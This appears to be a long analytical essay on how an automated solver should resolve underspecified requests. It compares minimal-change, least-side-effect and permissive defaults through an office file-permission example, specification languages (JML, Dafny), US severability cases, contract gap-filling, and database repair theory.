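*When Models Edit Too Much*, whose benchmark measures how far models rewrite code beyond the known repair, offers some direct evidence. Three developers with five to ten years' experience each compared 100 pairs of repairs and chose the one they found easier to review and understand. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same faulty function and passed its tests, and the developers could not see which model had written either. In 94.8% of the pairs with a majority for one repair, the preferred repair had the smaller excess edit distance. The majority also preferred the repair with less added branching and nesting, another measure of how hard code is to follow,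 in 72.7% of the pairs where the repairs differed on that measure.

All three developers also gave the same answer on 77 of the 100 pairs. But they only reported which repair seemed easier to review, and the study didn't measure how long a review took or how many mistakes the reviewers caught. The benchmark's functions averaged only about ten lines, and the reviewers were acquaintances of the researchers.

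Ease of review could justify a default that is wrong more often than the alternative. Suppose small edits are wrong in 20% of tasks and reviewers catch 90% of those mistakes, while larger edits are wrong in 10% of tasks and reviewers catch half. Small edits then leave undetected mistakes in 2% of tasks, compared with 5% for larger ones. The solver can rely on this argument without knowing what the author wanted, as long as someone who does know will review the work.

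The argument therefore assumes that authors in general want to check the work and can tell when it is wrong. Their intentions still decide which answer is right, but they do so at the review. If nobody reviews the work, the argument does not support minimal change. Even when somebody does, reviewers may catch few of the mistakes, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' finding that people rarely proposed alternatives to an AI's choices unprompted suggests.

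A small edit can also be hard to check even when it is easy to read. A reviewer will understand the edit to the shared constant at once, but the nine other callers it affects don't appear among the changed lines. The longer repair takes more reading, but its changed lines show exactly where the new time limit applies. The human comparison doesn't show how well reviewers would handle these two kinds of repair, because its faults were local and a small edit could fix them.

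The argument from review favours minimal change when people review the text, and least side effect when they review a list of consequences. Given a list like those Fisler and colleagues' tool produces, a reviewer in the office would find no unrequested changes for B, so B would be the easiest to check.

### The smallest worst case

A solver that can't tell which default is right might try to avoid doing very badly on any of them. It could measure how far each solution falls short of the best available on each default, and choose the one whose worst shortfall is smallest. Decision theorists call this minimising the maximum regret. For A, B and C in the access-rule example, the shortfalls are:

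| Solution | Extra edits | Extra unrequested effects | Fewer pairs permitted | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

B and C tie, and A loses. This argument appears to use no facts about the author, authors in general or anyone else.

But the result depends on the units, as it did with the weighted sum. If the solver counts each edit as ten units, the worst shortfalls become 8 for A and 10 for both B and C, so A wins.

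The solver could remove the units by dividing each shortfall by the largest one on the same default. Every solution then has a worst shortfall of 1, because A permits the fewest pairs, C has the most unrequested effects, and B and C tie for the most edits.

Ranking the solutions on each default is a better reply. B comes first on side effects, second on permissions and joint last on edits, while A and C each come last outright on one default. If tied solutions share the average of their places, B's worst place is 2.5 and the others' is 3, so B wins whatever units are used. But this method has the same weakness as the points system. If the solver adds D to the list, B and C tie with a worst place of 3.5.

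The original shortfalls also depend on the list. The two compromises between B and C, opening F4 to guests only or to staff only, each have a worst shortfall of only 3 when every unit counts equally. A solver that considered them would therefore choose one of them over A, B and C.

Regret makes more sense when there is something definite to measure it against. Turner and colleagues measure it against the reward the designers would have given if they had specified it correctly. In the office example, the equivalent is the table the author had in mind. For each table the author might have wanted, the solver can count the user-file pairs it would get wrong.

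| Solver's choice | Author wanted A | Author wanted B | Author wanted C | Author wanted D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

If the author wanted one of A, B or C, the solver should choose B, because it gets at most five pairs wrong, while A and C could each get eight wrong. This is a better argument for B than any based on the three counts, since it uses a single unit and needs no probabilities. But it assumes that wrongly opening a file is as bad as wrongly closing one, which Saltzer and Schroeder would dispute.

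It also depends on leaving out D. If the author might have wanted any of the four, every choice could get eight pairs wrong, so all four tie. If the author might have wanted any of the 128 tables that meet the requirement, every choice could get all 18 undecided pairs wrong. If the solver leaves out both C and D, on the grounds that people who ask for a restriction rarely want new permissions, A and B tie. The answer depends on which tables the solver lists, and it can only choose them using some idea of what people who write such requests tend to want.

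## Can a published convention fix the order?

A convention could settle the order of the defaults without anyone having to show that the order is the best one. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France, and either rule works because everyone on the road knows it. If an office announces which default its solver applies first, people who write tasks can take that order into account, and the solver can fill in whatever they leave out without guessing what they wanted.

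Suppose the office with five users and four files publishes one of two orders. The table shows what an author would have to write to get each of the four main solutions. In the second order, least side effect breaks the ties.

| Solution wanted | Least side effect first | Minimal change first |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody may read F1 | Guests must not read F1 |
| B | Guests must not read F1 | Guests must not read F1, and no other permission may change |
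| C | Guests must not read F1, and everything else must be open | The same |
| D | Nobody may read F1, and everyone must be able to read the other files | The same |

An author who knows which of the two orders applies can get any of the four solutions. The order determines what the short request means, and therefore which authors have to write something else.

### "And nothing else changes"

People who write formal specifications for software have relied on conventions like this for decades. A procedure's specification usually includes a postcondition, which must hold when the procedure ends. If the postcondition of a withdrawal procedure is only that the balance has fallen by $30, a procedure that also deletes the customer's address satisfies it.

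*On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) traces this to the lack of a concise way to state that a procedure changes only what it has to. Specification writers can list everything that each procedure leaves unchanged, but the lists are long and need updating whenever somebody adds a variable. With 20 procedures and 50 variables, they could run to nearly 1,000 entries.

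Borgida and colleagues adapt an idea from AI research. For each variable, the writer of a specification states which procedures can change it and when. For example, if a customer's address has changed, somebody must have run the procedure for changing addresses. It follows that a withdrawal does not change the address, and 50 statements can replace 1,000. They add that writing these statements reminds specification writers of changes they forgot to mention.

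Such a statement becomes part of the requirement, so it excludes some solutions rather than ranking them. A language can also define what it means when the author leaves the statement out.

### Two languages, opposite defaults

The Java Modeling Language (JML) is a notation for specifying Java programs. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that code meets its specification. Both let authors add a frame condition, a clause that lists the parts of memory a procedure may change. They differ in what happens if the author leaves the clause out.

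If a JML specification omits the clause listing what a procedure may modify, the procedure may change everything, according to the tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that checks JML specifications. The Dafny manual gives the opposite rule. Without the clause, a procedure may create new objects and modify those, but it may not modify anything that already existed.

Suppose an author specifies a procedure with the postcondition "guests cannot read F1" and no frame condition. A JML tool would accept an implementation that produced any of solutions A to D, or one that also erased the payroll. Dafny's verifier would reject all of them, because the permission table existed before the procedure ran and the author hasn't allowed any changes to it.

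The default therefore requires the Dafny author to name the table in a frame condition. But if the table is a single array, naming it permits changes to every entry, and all four solutions pass again. A frame condition can single out one field of an object but not one element of an array, so to get solution B, the author must also write a postcondition that the other 18 entries stay the same.

JML's default resembles the weakest-solution default, because it leaves the procedure as free as possible. Dafny's is a strict form of least side effect, in which the procedure may not change existing memory unless the author allows it. Either could reasonably be called conservative, JML's because it limits what callers may assume and Dafny's because it restricts what the procedure may do.

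The draft second edition of the *Java Modeling Language (JML) Reference Manual* (Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich, 2026) describes JML's defaults for a procedure with no specification as sound but "too general to be useful". Any implementation satisfies them, but nobody can prove anything about a program that relies on the procedure. The manual therefore advises users to write a proper specification for any procedure that other code calls.

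One likely reason to accept that drawback is that JML also has to handle library code that nobody has specified. The assumption that such code changes nothing would often be false, and any proof that relied on it would be worthless. Dafny can use the stricter rule because its verifier normally checks that the procedure's code obeys it.

JML's default is also easier to override than Dafny's. A JML programmer can mark a procedure as "pure", which changes the default so that the procedure may modify nothing that existed before the call. A Dafny programmer can't remove the default restriction with a single word, because the language has no wildcard for "this procedure may modify anything".

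JML has used both defaults. Its early versions, like the older Larch family of specification languages, had the default that Dafny has now. When JML's designers reversed it, specifications that omitted the clause guaranteed less than before, although their text hadn't changed.

JML's designers didn't always choose the more cautious default. If an author specifies a procedure but doesn't say whether it may run forever, the default is that it must finish. Cok and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite default would be more conservative and more sound, but they chose this one because procedures that finish are far more common. For a procedure with no specification at all, the draft manual instead favors soundness over the usual case and assumes that the procedure might never finish.

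Even a published rule can be interpreted in different ways. According to Dafny's manual, "modify" means "write to", so a procedure breaks the rule if it changes a protected value and later restores it. JML officially uses the same meaning, but according to the manual, the JML tool KeY allows temporary changes as long as the procedure undoes them. In the earlier shopping example, unlocking the house and locking it again would break Dafny's rule but satisfy KeY's. Two tools for the same language can therefore give different results for the same code and specification.

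These conventions work well for their users, but they make opposite choices, so a convention can settle an order without showing which order is best. Authors who forget the convention also find out from their tools. Dafny's verifier reports an error, and with JML the proofs about calling code fail. Most requests have no such check, so someone who writes "guests must not read F1" in an email gets no warning.

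### Eighteen words in a telephone law

American judges disagree openly about conventions of this kind. When part of a statute is unconstitutional, a court must decide how much of the rest to keep, and it can't ask the legislature that passed the statute. The rules for this decision are called severability doctrine.

The Supreme Court case *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) concerned a 1991 law that banned almost all automated calls to mobile phones. In 2015, Congress added 18 words to exempt calls "made solely to collect a debt owed to or guaranteed by the United States". Four political organisations that wanted to make automated calls argued that the exemption favoured debt collection over political speech, and asked the Court to strike down the whole ban.

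Six of the nine justices found that the law violated the First Amendment. But seven, including three who would have upheld the exception, concluded that the remedy was to remove the exception and keep the ban. The challengers won their constitutional argument but still couldn't make their calls, and collectors of government debt, who weren't parties to the case, lost their permission to call.

Justice Gorsuch would have stopped the government from enforcing the ban against the challengers and left the exception alone. The three possible remedies compare as follows:

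| Remedy | Words deleted | Challengers | Collectors of government debt | Other callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the exception | 18 | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Strike down the ban | The whole ban | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Don't enforce the ban against the challengers | None | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, unless they also win in court |

In the table, the defaults favor different remedies. Striking down the ban restricts callers least, while Gorsuch's remedy edits nothing and affects only the people who sued. But the justices also disagreed about the requirement. Justice Kavanaugh, who announced the judgment, saw the violation as unequal treatment, which removing the exception cures completely. Gorsuch concluded that the ban on the challengers' speech was itself unconstitutional, in which case removing the exception cures nothing. No order among the defaults could have resolved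 that part of the dispute.

Gorsuch and Kavanaugh also disagreed about side effects. Gorsuch objected that removing the exception harmed debt collectors who had no part in the case. Kavanaugh replied that Gorsuch's remedy would do more harm, because later courts would have to follow the decision and allow almost everyone to make automated calls. The ban on the "other callers" in the table would then soon end, and people who hate such calls would receive many more. Which remedy has fewer unrequested effects depends on whether effects in later cases are counted.

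How much the Court changed also depends on the baseline. Removing the exception took away a right that debt collectors had under the law as it stood in 2020, but it restored the text Congress first wrote in 1991 and so changed nothing relative to that original.

### A presumption in place of a guess

Kavanaugh based his choice of remedy on two published rules. The first is a severability clause, a provision that the rest of a law survives if a court strikes down part of it. The telephone law belongs to the Communications Act, which has contained one since 1934, long before Congress wrote either the ban or the exception. The second rule is that when there is no such clause, a court presumes it can remove the invalid part as long as the remainder can function as a law. The ban had functioned without the exception for more than 20 years.

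Kavanaugh gave a reason for the presumption that would apply equally to a solver with no model of the author. Courts used to ask whether Congress would have wanted the rest of the law without the invalid part. He considered this question unproductive, because judges are badly placed to work out what an earlier Congress would have wanted in a situation it never considered. A presumption lets them decide the case without doing so. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito joined this part of his opinion, although four other justices agreed with the result.

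Fourteen years earlier, the Court had given intent a much larger role. *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood of Northern New England* (2006) concerned a New Hampshire law that required doctors to notify a parent before performing an abortion on a minor, with no exception for emergencies that threatened the minor's health but not her life. A unanimous Court preferred to block only the unconstitutional uses of the law, but it held that the choice of remedy depends on what the legislature intended. It sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether New Hampshire's legislators would have preferred a narrower law to none.

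New Hampshire's law also contained a severability clause, so the legislators had apparently answered that question in advance. But the challengers argued that the legislature would have preferred no law, and the Court treated the matter as open. In *Ayotte*, the clause was evidence of the legislature's wishes that a court could weigh against other evidence. Kavanaugh later wrote that a court should follow such a clause except in extraordinary circumstances.

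The office can treat its published order as evidence about the author or as a binding rule. If the order is evidence, a solver should weigh other evidence about the author and depart from the order when that evidence is strong enough. If the order is binding, the solver can ignore everything except the request, so only a binding order works for a solver that knows nothing about authors.

Justices Gorsuch and Thomas rejected the presumption of severability in *Barr*. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, they argued that severing part of a statute amounts to rewriting it. Their objection is about who has the authority to choose a new law when the old one fails, which a convention for how to choose doesn't settle. It applies whether or not judges can guess what Congress wanted.

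### Rules that bind without describing intent

William Baude and Stephen Sachs give the strongest theoretical case for binding conventions in *The Law of Interpretation* (2017). They argue that the law already includes rules of interpretation, and that such a rule can determine a text's legal effect even if it isn't evidence of what the drafters had in mind. In their view, many lawyers overlook these rules because they treat interpretation as a search for what a text means or what its drafters intended. Others overlook them because they think the language often leaves a question unsettled, so that judges have to make policy.

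American federal law has a rule like this for repeals. Suppose Congress passes one law, repeals it with a second, and later repeals the second. The first law does not come back into force unless Congress expressly provides for it. The rule applies even if some members who voted for the last repeal expected the first law to return, so nobody needs to find out how many did.

If the office's published order had this status, "guests must not read F1" would require B in that office, just as a price without a currency symbol in a French shop is in euros. A solver that chose B would therefore make no claim about what the author wanted. An author who wanted A would have written the wrong request, and the solver would have carried it out correctly.

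But Baude and Sachs rely on an existing legal system, with institutions that can make rules and people who accept them. They explain why a judge should follow a rule of interpretation that is already law, even if we can imagine a better one. A solver's designer who hasn't yet published an order can't justify choosing it on the grounds that it is already in force, and so needs some other reason.

### What should silence mean?

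Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner studied that choice for contracts in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Contracts never cover everything, so the law supplies default terms that apply unless the parties agree otherwise. The usual advice was to choose the terms that most parties would have wanted, because this saves most of them from writing their own. JML's rule that procedures must finish follows the same reasoning.

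Ayres and Gertner showed that it can be better to fill a gap in a contract with a term the parties would not want. This "penalty default" gives at least one party a reason to speak up. For example, if a contract for the sale of goods leaves out the price, American courts can fill in a reasonable one. If it leaves out the quantity, they generally won't enforce it, so the default quantity is in effect zero. The parties rarely want that, but they can easily write down a quantity, which a court would struggle to work out afterwards.

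A penalty default can also make one party share information with the other. In *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to engineers, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court held that the carrier did not have to pay for losses it had no reason to foresee. A miller who wants cover for unusually large losses therefore has to tell the carrier about them, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

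JML's default frame condition has a similar effect, whatever its designers' reasons. It permits every change, which is so unhelpful that authors have to write a better specification. The office could do the same by denying everyone all access except what the request grants, a rule that looked absurd earlier. Nobody who writes "guests must not read F1" wants that result, so authors who know the rule will list who should keep which files, and the solver will have a complete table to work from.

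Both ways of choosing a default require knowledge about authors. The designer needs to know which terms most people want or, to choose a useful penalty, what authors will want to avoid and how easily they can write the alternative. With a published convention, the convention's writer, rather than the solver, has to learn this, and can consult people and take months over it. This is better than guessing afresh in each task, but the order still depends on what people want.

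### Authors who never read the rules

The argument for a convention assumes that authors know about it. Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, surveyed 137 congressional staff who help draft federal laws. They knew and used some of the courts' rules of interpretation, but were unaware of others and rejected some that they knew. The teacher who asked an AI agent about aquarium tickets is much less likely to have read a document about how the agent ranks its defaults.

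A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a published order gives a share q of authors what they want without further instructions, and a share k of all authors know the order. Authors who know it and want something else add an instruction, at a cost of c. Those who don't know it and want something else get the wrong solution, at a cost of L. The average cost per task is then

(1 − q) × (kc + (1 − k)L)

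The table uses a cost of 1 for adding an instruction and 10 for a wrong solution.

| Authors who know the order | Order suits 80% | Order suits 60% | Order suits nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Half | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Choosing an order that suits 60% of authors instead of 80% increases the loss per task by only 0.2 if every author knows the order, but by 2 if none of them do. A well-known convention can therefore be fairly arbitrary, like which side of the road to drive on, but the fewer authors know it, the more closely it has to match what they would have wanted anyway.

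The last column shows a penalty default, which does the most damage among authors who haven't heard of it. The table may overstate that damage, because authors who lose access to all their files will soon learn the rule and write their next request with it in mind. By contrast, an author who gets C by mistake may learn nothing about the convention.

The convention also has to specify more than the order. "Least side effect first" is incomplete without a baseline. In the earlier example of the running tap, one baseline led the solver to turn off the heating and the other led it to flood the floor. "Minimal change first" also requires a definition of an edit. The office's short request produces A if the permissions are in a single rule and B if each user-file pair has its own entry, so an author who doesn't know how the permissions are stored can't predict the result from the order alone.

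## What can a solver do without an order?

If nobody has published an order, a solver could leave the defaults unranked. It could act only on what all the candidate solutions have in common, do nothing until somebody settles the question, or return every non-dominated solution for a person to choose from. Database researchers have worked out the first option in detail, though mainly for answering queries, which doesn't require changing anything.

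### True in every repair

In *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999) asked which answers a user can trust when a database breaks its own rules. Their approach, consistent query answering, accepts an answer only if it is true in every minimal repair of the database. A repair adds or deletes rows until the database obeys the rules, and it is minimal if making only some of those changes would not be enough.

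Wijsen's *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* gives an example with three rows. Each supplier number should appear only once, but S2 appears twice with different status ratings.

| Number | Name | Status | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Smith | 20 | London |
| S2 | Jones | 10 | Paris |
| S2 | Jones | 15 | Paris |

Deleting either of the S2 rows repairs the table. "S2 has a lower status than S1" is true in both repairs, so it is a consistent answer, whereas "S2 has status 10" is true in only one. The answers also depend on which repairs are allowed. If only deletions are allowed, there are certainly two suppliers. If a repair may instead give one of the S2 rows a new supplier number, there could be three.

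Getting these answers doesn't require choosing a repair or changing the table. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* explains that this is useful in practice because a user may not have permission to correct the data, or a later transaction may correct it anyway.

A solver that edited the table to keep only the rows shared by both repairs would delete both S2 rows, because only the S1 row appears in both. Arenas and colleagues point out that such an intersection is not itself a repair. It also loses information that was never in doubt, such as that Jones is a supplier in Paris.

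### How hard it is to find the common ground

A solver usually can't check every repair. If 20 suppliers each have two conflicting rows, there are 2²⁰ repairs, more than a million. Koutris and Wijsen proved that some questions can still be answered quickly. Their theorem applies to databases where every table has a primary key (a column or set of columns whose values should not repeat). It covers yes-or-no questions that ask whether matching rows exist and use each table at most once. Every such question falls into one of three levels of difficulty, and a procedure can determine which.

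Suppose one table gives each employee's home office, and another names managers. Both may contain conflicting rows.

| Question | What the second table should contain | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone's home office in Paris? | Not needed | An ordinary database query is enough |
| Does anyone manage their own home office? | One manager per office | Polynomial time, but it needs a more powerful query language |
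| Does anyone manage a shift at their own home office? | One manager per office and shift | coNP-complete |

To answer the Paris question, the solver checks whether some employee has only rows that say Paris. If so, that employee is in Paris in every repair. If not, some repair puts everyone elsewhere. For the question about shifts, one repair where the answer is "no" would prove that "yes" is not certain, but no known method always finds such a repair in polynomial time. Wijsen adds that the most common ways of joining tables fall into the two easier levels.

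These results are for a fixed question and describe how the work grows with the database. In *Getting to the Root*, Hannula (2026) lets the question grow too. Taken as a group, even questions at the easiest level then become very hard, probably harder than coNP-complete problems.

Hannula also identifies a large exception. Suppose ten tables lead from an order to its customer, from the customer to a branch, and so on, and the question is whether some order is certain to lead all the way to the end. Evaluating the usual query directly can take time proportional to n¹⁰ for a database of size n. A solver can instead take time proportional to n by working backwards from the last table and discarding each group of conflicting rows if any row in it leads nowhere. Hannula proves that a polynomial-time method exists whenever each key is a single column and a limited number of the question's unknowns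 determine all the others through the keys. In this example, the order determines all the other unknowns. With keys of two columns, the problem can be hard even when the keys determine every unknown from the start.

### Which repairs count

Consistent query answering favors minimal change over the other two defaults, because it considers only minimal repairs. Applied directly to the office, it may settle every question. As with minimal change, the result depends on how the permissions are stored. The only minimal repair is B if the database has one row for each open user-file pair, and A if it has one row for each group and file.

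Different definitions of "minimal" can also lead to different repairs. Suppose three rows assign Ann to locker 1, Carl to locker 1 and Carl to locker 2, although each person should have one locker and each locker one person. The solver can delete the middle row or delete the other two. Both repairs are minimal in the sense used so far, and they have no row in common. If the solver minimizes the number of deletions, it will delete only the middle row. If somebody has marked the middle row as more reliable than the others, it will keep that row and delete the other two.

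Wijsen, whose example has the same structure, observes that definitions of minimal change are nearly always "agnostic of the meaning of the data". He would like restrictions on repairs to capture more of that meaning. These would leave fewer questions open, but someone who understands the data would have to supply them.

### Eight undecided pairs

A solver could avoid putting minimal change first by looking for what the solutions that different defaults recommend have in common. In the access-rule example, A, B and C all let everyone read F2 and F3 (ten open pairs), and all keep the two guests out of F1. They differ on the other eight pairs, which are the three for staff access to F1 and the five for everyone's access to F4.

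If the office only wanted to know what was certain, the solver could report the 12 settled pairs and stop. But the office wants a working set of permissions, and each undecided pair has to be open or closed when somebody tries to read the file.

| What happens to the eight undecided pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| The solver closes them | A |
| The solver leaves them as they were | B |
| The solver opens them | C |
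| The solver reverses them | D |

Each default's answer reappears as a way to handle the pairs that the solver left undecided. D also appears, although it played no part in identifying those pairs.

A solver can follow several approaches that could each be described as taking no position on the undecided pairs, but they lead to different answers. Leaving the pairs as they were favours B. Leaving as much of the text alone as possible means removing F1 from the existing rule, which gives A. Opening only what the instructions clearly permit also gives A, while closing only what they clearly forbid gives C.

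The solver also can't avoid the problem by marking the pairs as "pending" until someone rules on them. If a member of staff tries to open F1 in the meantime, the system either shows the file or doesn't, so some solution is in force until an administrator decides. The mark is still useful because it shows the administrator that a decision is missing.

A majority vote on each pair selects B if only A, B and C are counted, because two of the three open F1 to staff and two of the three close F4. But if D is also counted, all eight pairs are tied.

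Doyle and Wellman describe a similar limit in reasoning. A system with conflicting evidence about a claim can suspend judgement by believing neither the claim nor its negation. But if one criterion favours suspending judgement and another favours taking a position, the system can't suspend judgement about that conflict as well, because it will either hold a belief about the claim or not.

### The hungry donkey

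Doyle and Wellman adapt an old puzzle about a donkey to show that suspending judgement can be irrational. A hungry donkey can eat a nearby bale of hay or a more distant bucket of apples. It prefers apples to hay and nearby food to distant food, so its preferences conflict. If it refuses to act until it resolves the conflict, it starves, even though either meal would keep it alive.

The donkey doesn't need to know which preference matters more, because even the worse meal is better than none. Similar reasoning applies to the employee who can both request and approve payments. One solution removes the permission to request and the other removes the permission to approve, so a solver that keeps only what both solutions allow would leave the employee unable to do either job.

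In Doyle and Wellman's opposite case, a parent finds two children fighting, and each says that the other started it. Here, believing one child at random is worse than believing neither. Suppose punishing an innocent child does 10 units of harm and letting the fight go unpunished does 2. With nothing to favour either child's story, picking one has an expected harm of 5. More generally, declining is better when

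D < p × W

where D is the harm from declining, W is the harm from a wrong choice, p is the probability of choosing wrongly, and a right choice does no harm. The donkey's D is enormous and its W is tiny, so it should eat even if it is certain to pick the worse meal.

A solver can rarely get these quantities from the task itself. Doyle and Wellman accept that suspending judgement can be rational when finding the right answer would take too long, but say that judging such cases requires estimates of how often conflicts arise and how much harm mistakes do. For example, if F1 contains last year's lunch menu, the solver can wait for the author to return from holiday, but if it contains salaries, guests can read them while the solver waits.

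The solver can still compare its options with doing nothing, which leaves guests able to read F1, by counting wrong pairs as in the earlier regret comparison. If the author wanted B, doing nothing gets only two pairs wrong, fewer than either A or C, so both of those can be worse than doing nothing. B always gets two fewer pairs wrong than doing nothing, whichever of the 128 acceptable tables the author wanted, because it changes only the two pairs that the author asked to change.

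This argument favours B without needing probabilities, but it assumes that mistakes about different pairs add up. It shows only that B is better than inaction, not that B is better than A for an author who wanted A. The guarantee can also be worth very little. By the same reasoning, the solver that turned off the running tap and then flooded the floor did better than inaction, because only the tap ended up different from how things would have been if it had done nothing.

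### Handing over a list

A solver can avoid the impossibility theorem by returning every non-dominated solution, because it then leaves the conflicts between them unresolved. Doyle and Wellman warn that the theorem usually applies again if a rule selects only the "best" of these solutions, since choosing one over another amounts to ranking them.

A list of solutions is useful only if somebody will pick from it; otherwise the solver still has no order to choose by. If the author picks, the solver is still asking them a question, but it comes at the end of the task and offers specific options, which can make it easier to answer than an open question. An author who sees B next to C will notice F4, which they may never have considered.

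The list also has to be short enough to read. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021) reports a survey of more than 100 developers about tools that generate patches. One question, reprinted in *Program Repair* (2022), asked how many patches they would review "before losing trust/interest in the technique". Most (72%) would review at most five, 22% would review up to ten, and the other 6% said it would depend on the situation. The developers were predicting their own patience, but their answers suggest that a list of 20 would lose most readers. Finding every good repair also generally takes longer than finding one, and 63% of the respondents would not wait more than an hour for results.

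Repair tools can easily exceed that limit. In *Understanding Automatically-Generated Patches Through Symbolic Invariant Differences*, Cashin, Martinez and colleagues worked with 50 patches for each faulty C program and 20 for each faulty Java program. They grouped patches that behave alike so that a developer could inspect one from each group. Their tool runs each version of the program on its tests, records conditions that always hold, such as "x is never negative", and groups patches with the same conditions.

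In one example, a mathematics library gave the wrong result for the greatest common divisor of 0 and 0. The tool grouped the developers' fix with one automatic patch, although the two differed in text. It put a second automatic patch in another group. That patch made a helper function always return early, which passed the tests but gave wrong answers on other inputs.

For most of the 12 programs, grouping roughly halved the number of patches to inspect, though Cashin and colleagues call the results preliminary. Even if they hold up, cutting 50 patches to 25, or 20 to 10, would still leave more than most of the surveyed developers would inspect. The groups also depend on the tests, and the method gives equal weight to every difference in behaviour.

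Keeping only non-dominated solutions sometimes produces a manageable list. It leaves six in the office example, and one search method for repairing conflicting specifications found about 4.5 on average. But the number can grow quickly. Suppose the office stores one entry for each user-file pair, and five F4 pairs are closed. Opening each one adds one edit and one unrequested effect but also permits one more pair, so no choice of which pairs to open dominates any other, and all 2⁵, or 32, solutions remain. With a second closed file, there are 1,024.

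The solver can leave less to read by asking only about the points where solutions disagree, instead of listing whole solutions. All 32 solutions agree on every pair outside F4, so five yes-or-no questions, one for each user, are enough to choose a solution. A second closed file adds five more questions but multiplies the number of solutions by 32. In the original office, where rules apply to groups, three questions distinguish all six solutions: whether staff should keep F1, whether staff should get F4, and whether guests should get F4.
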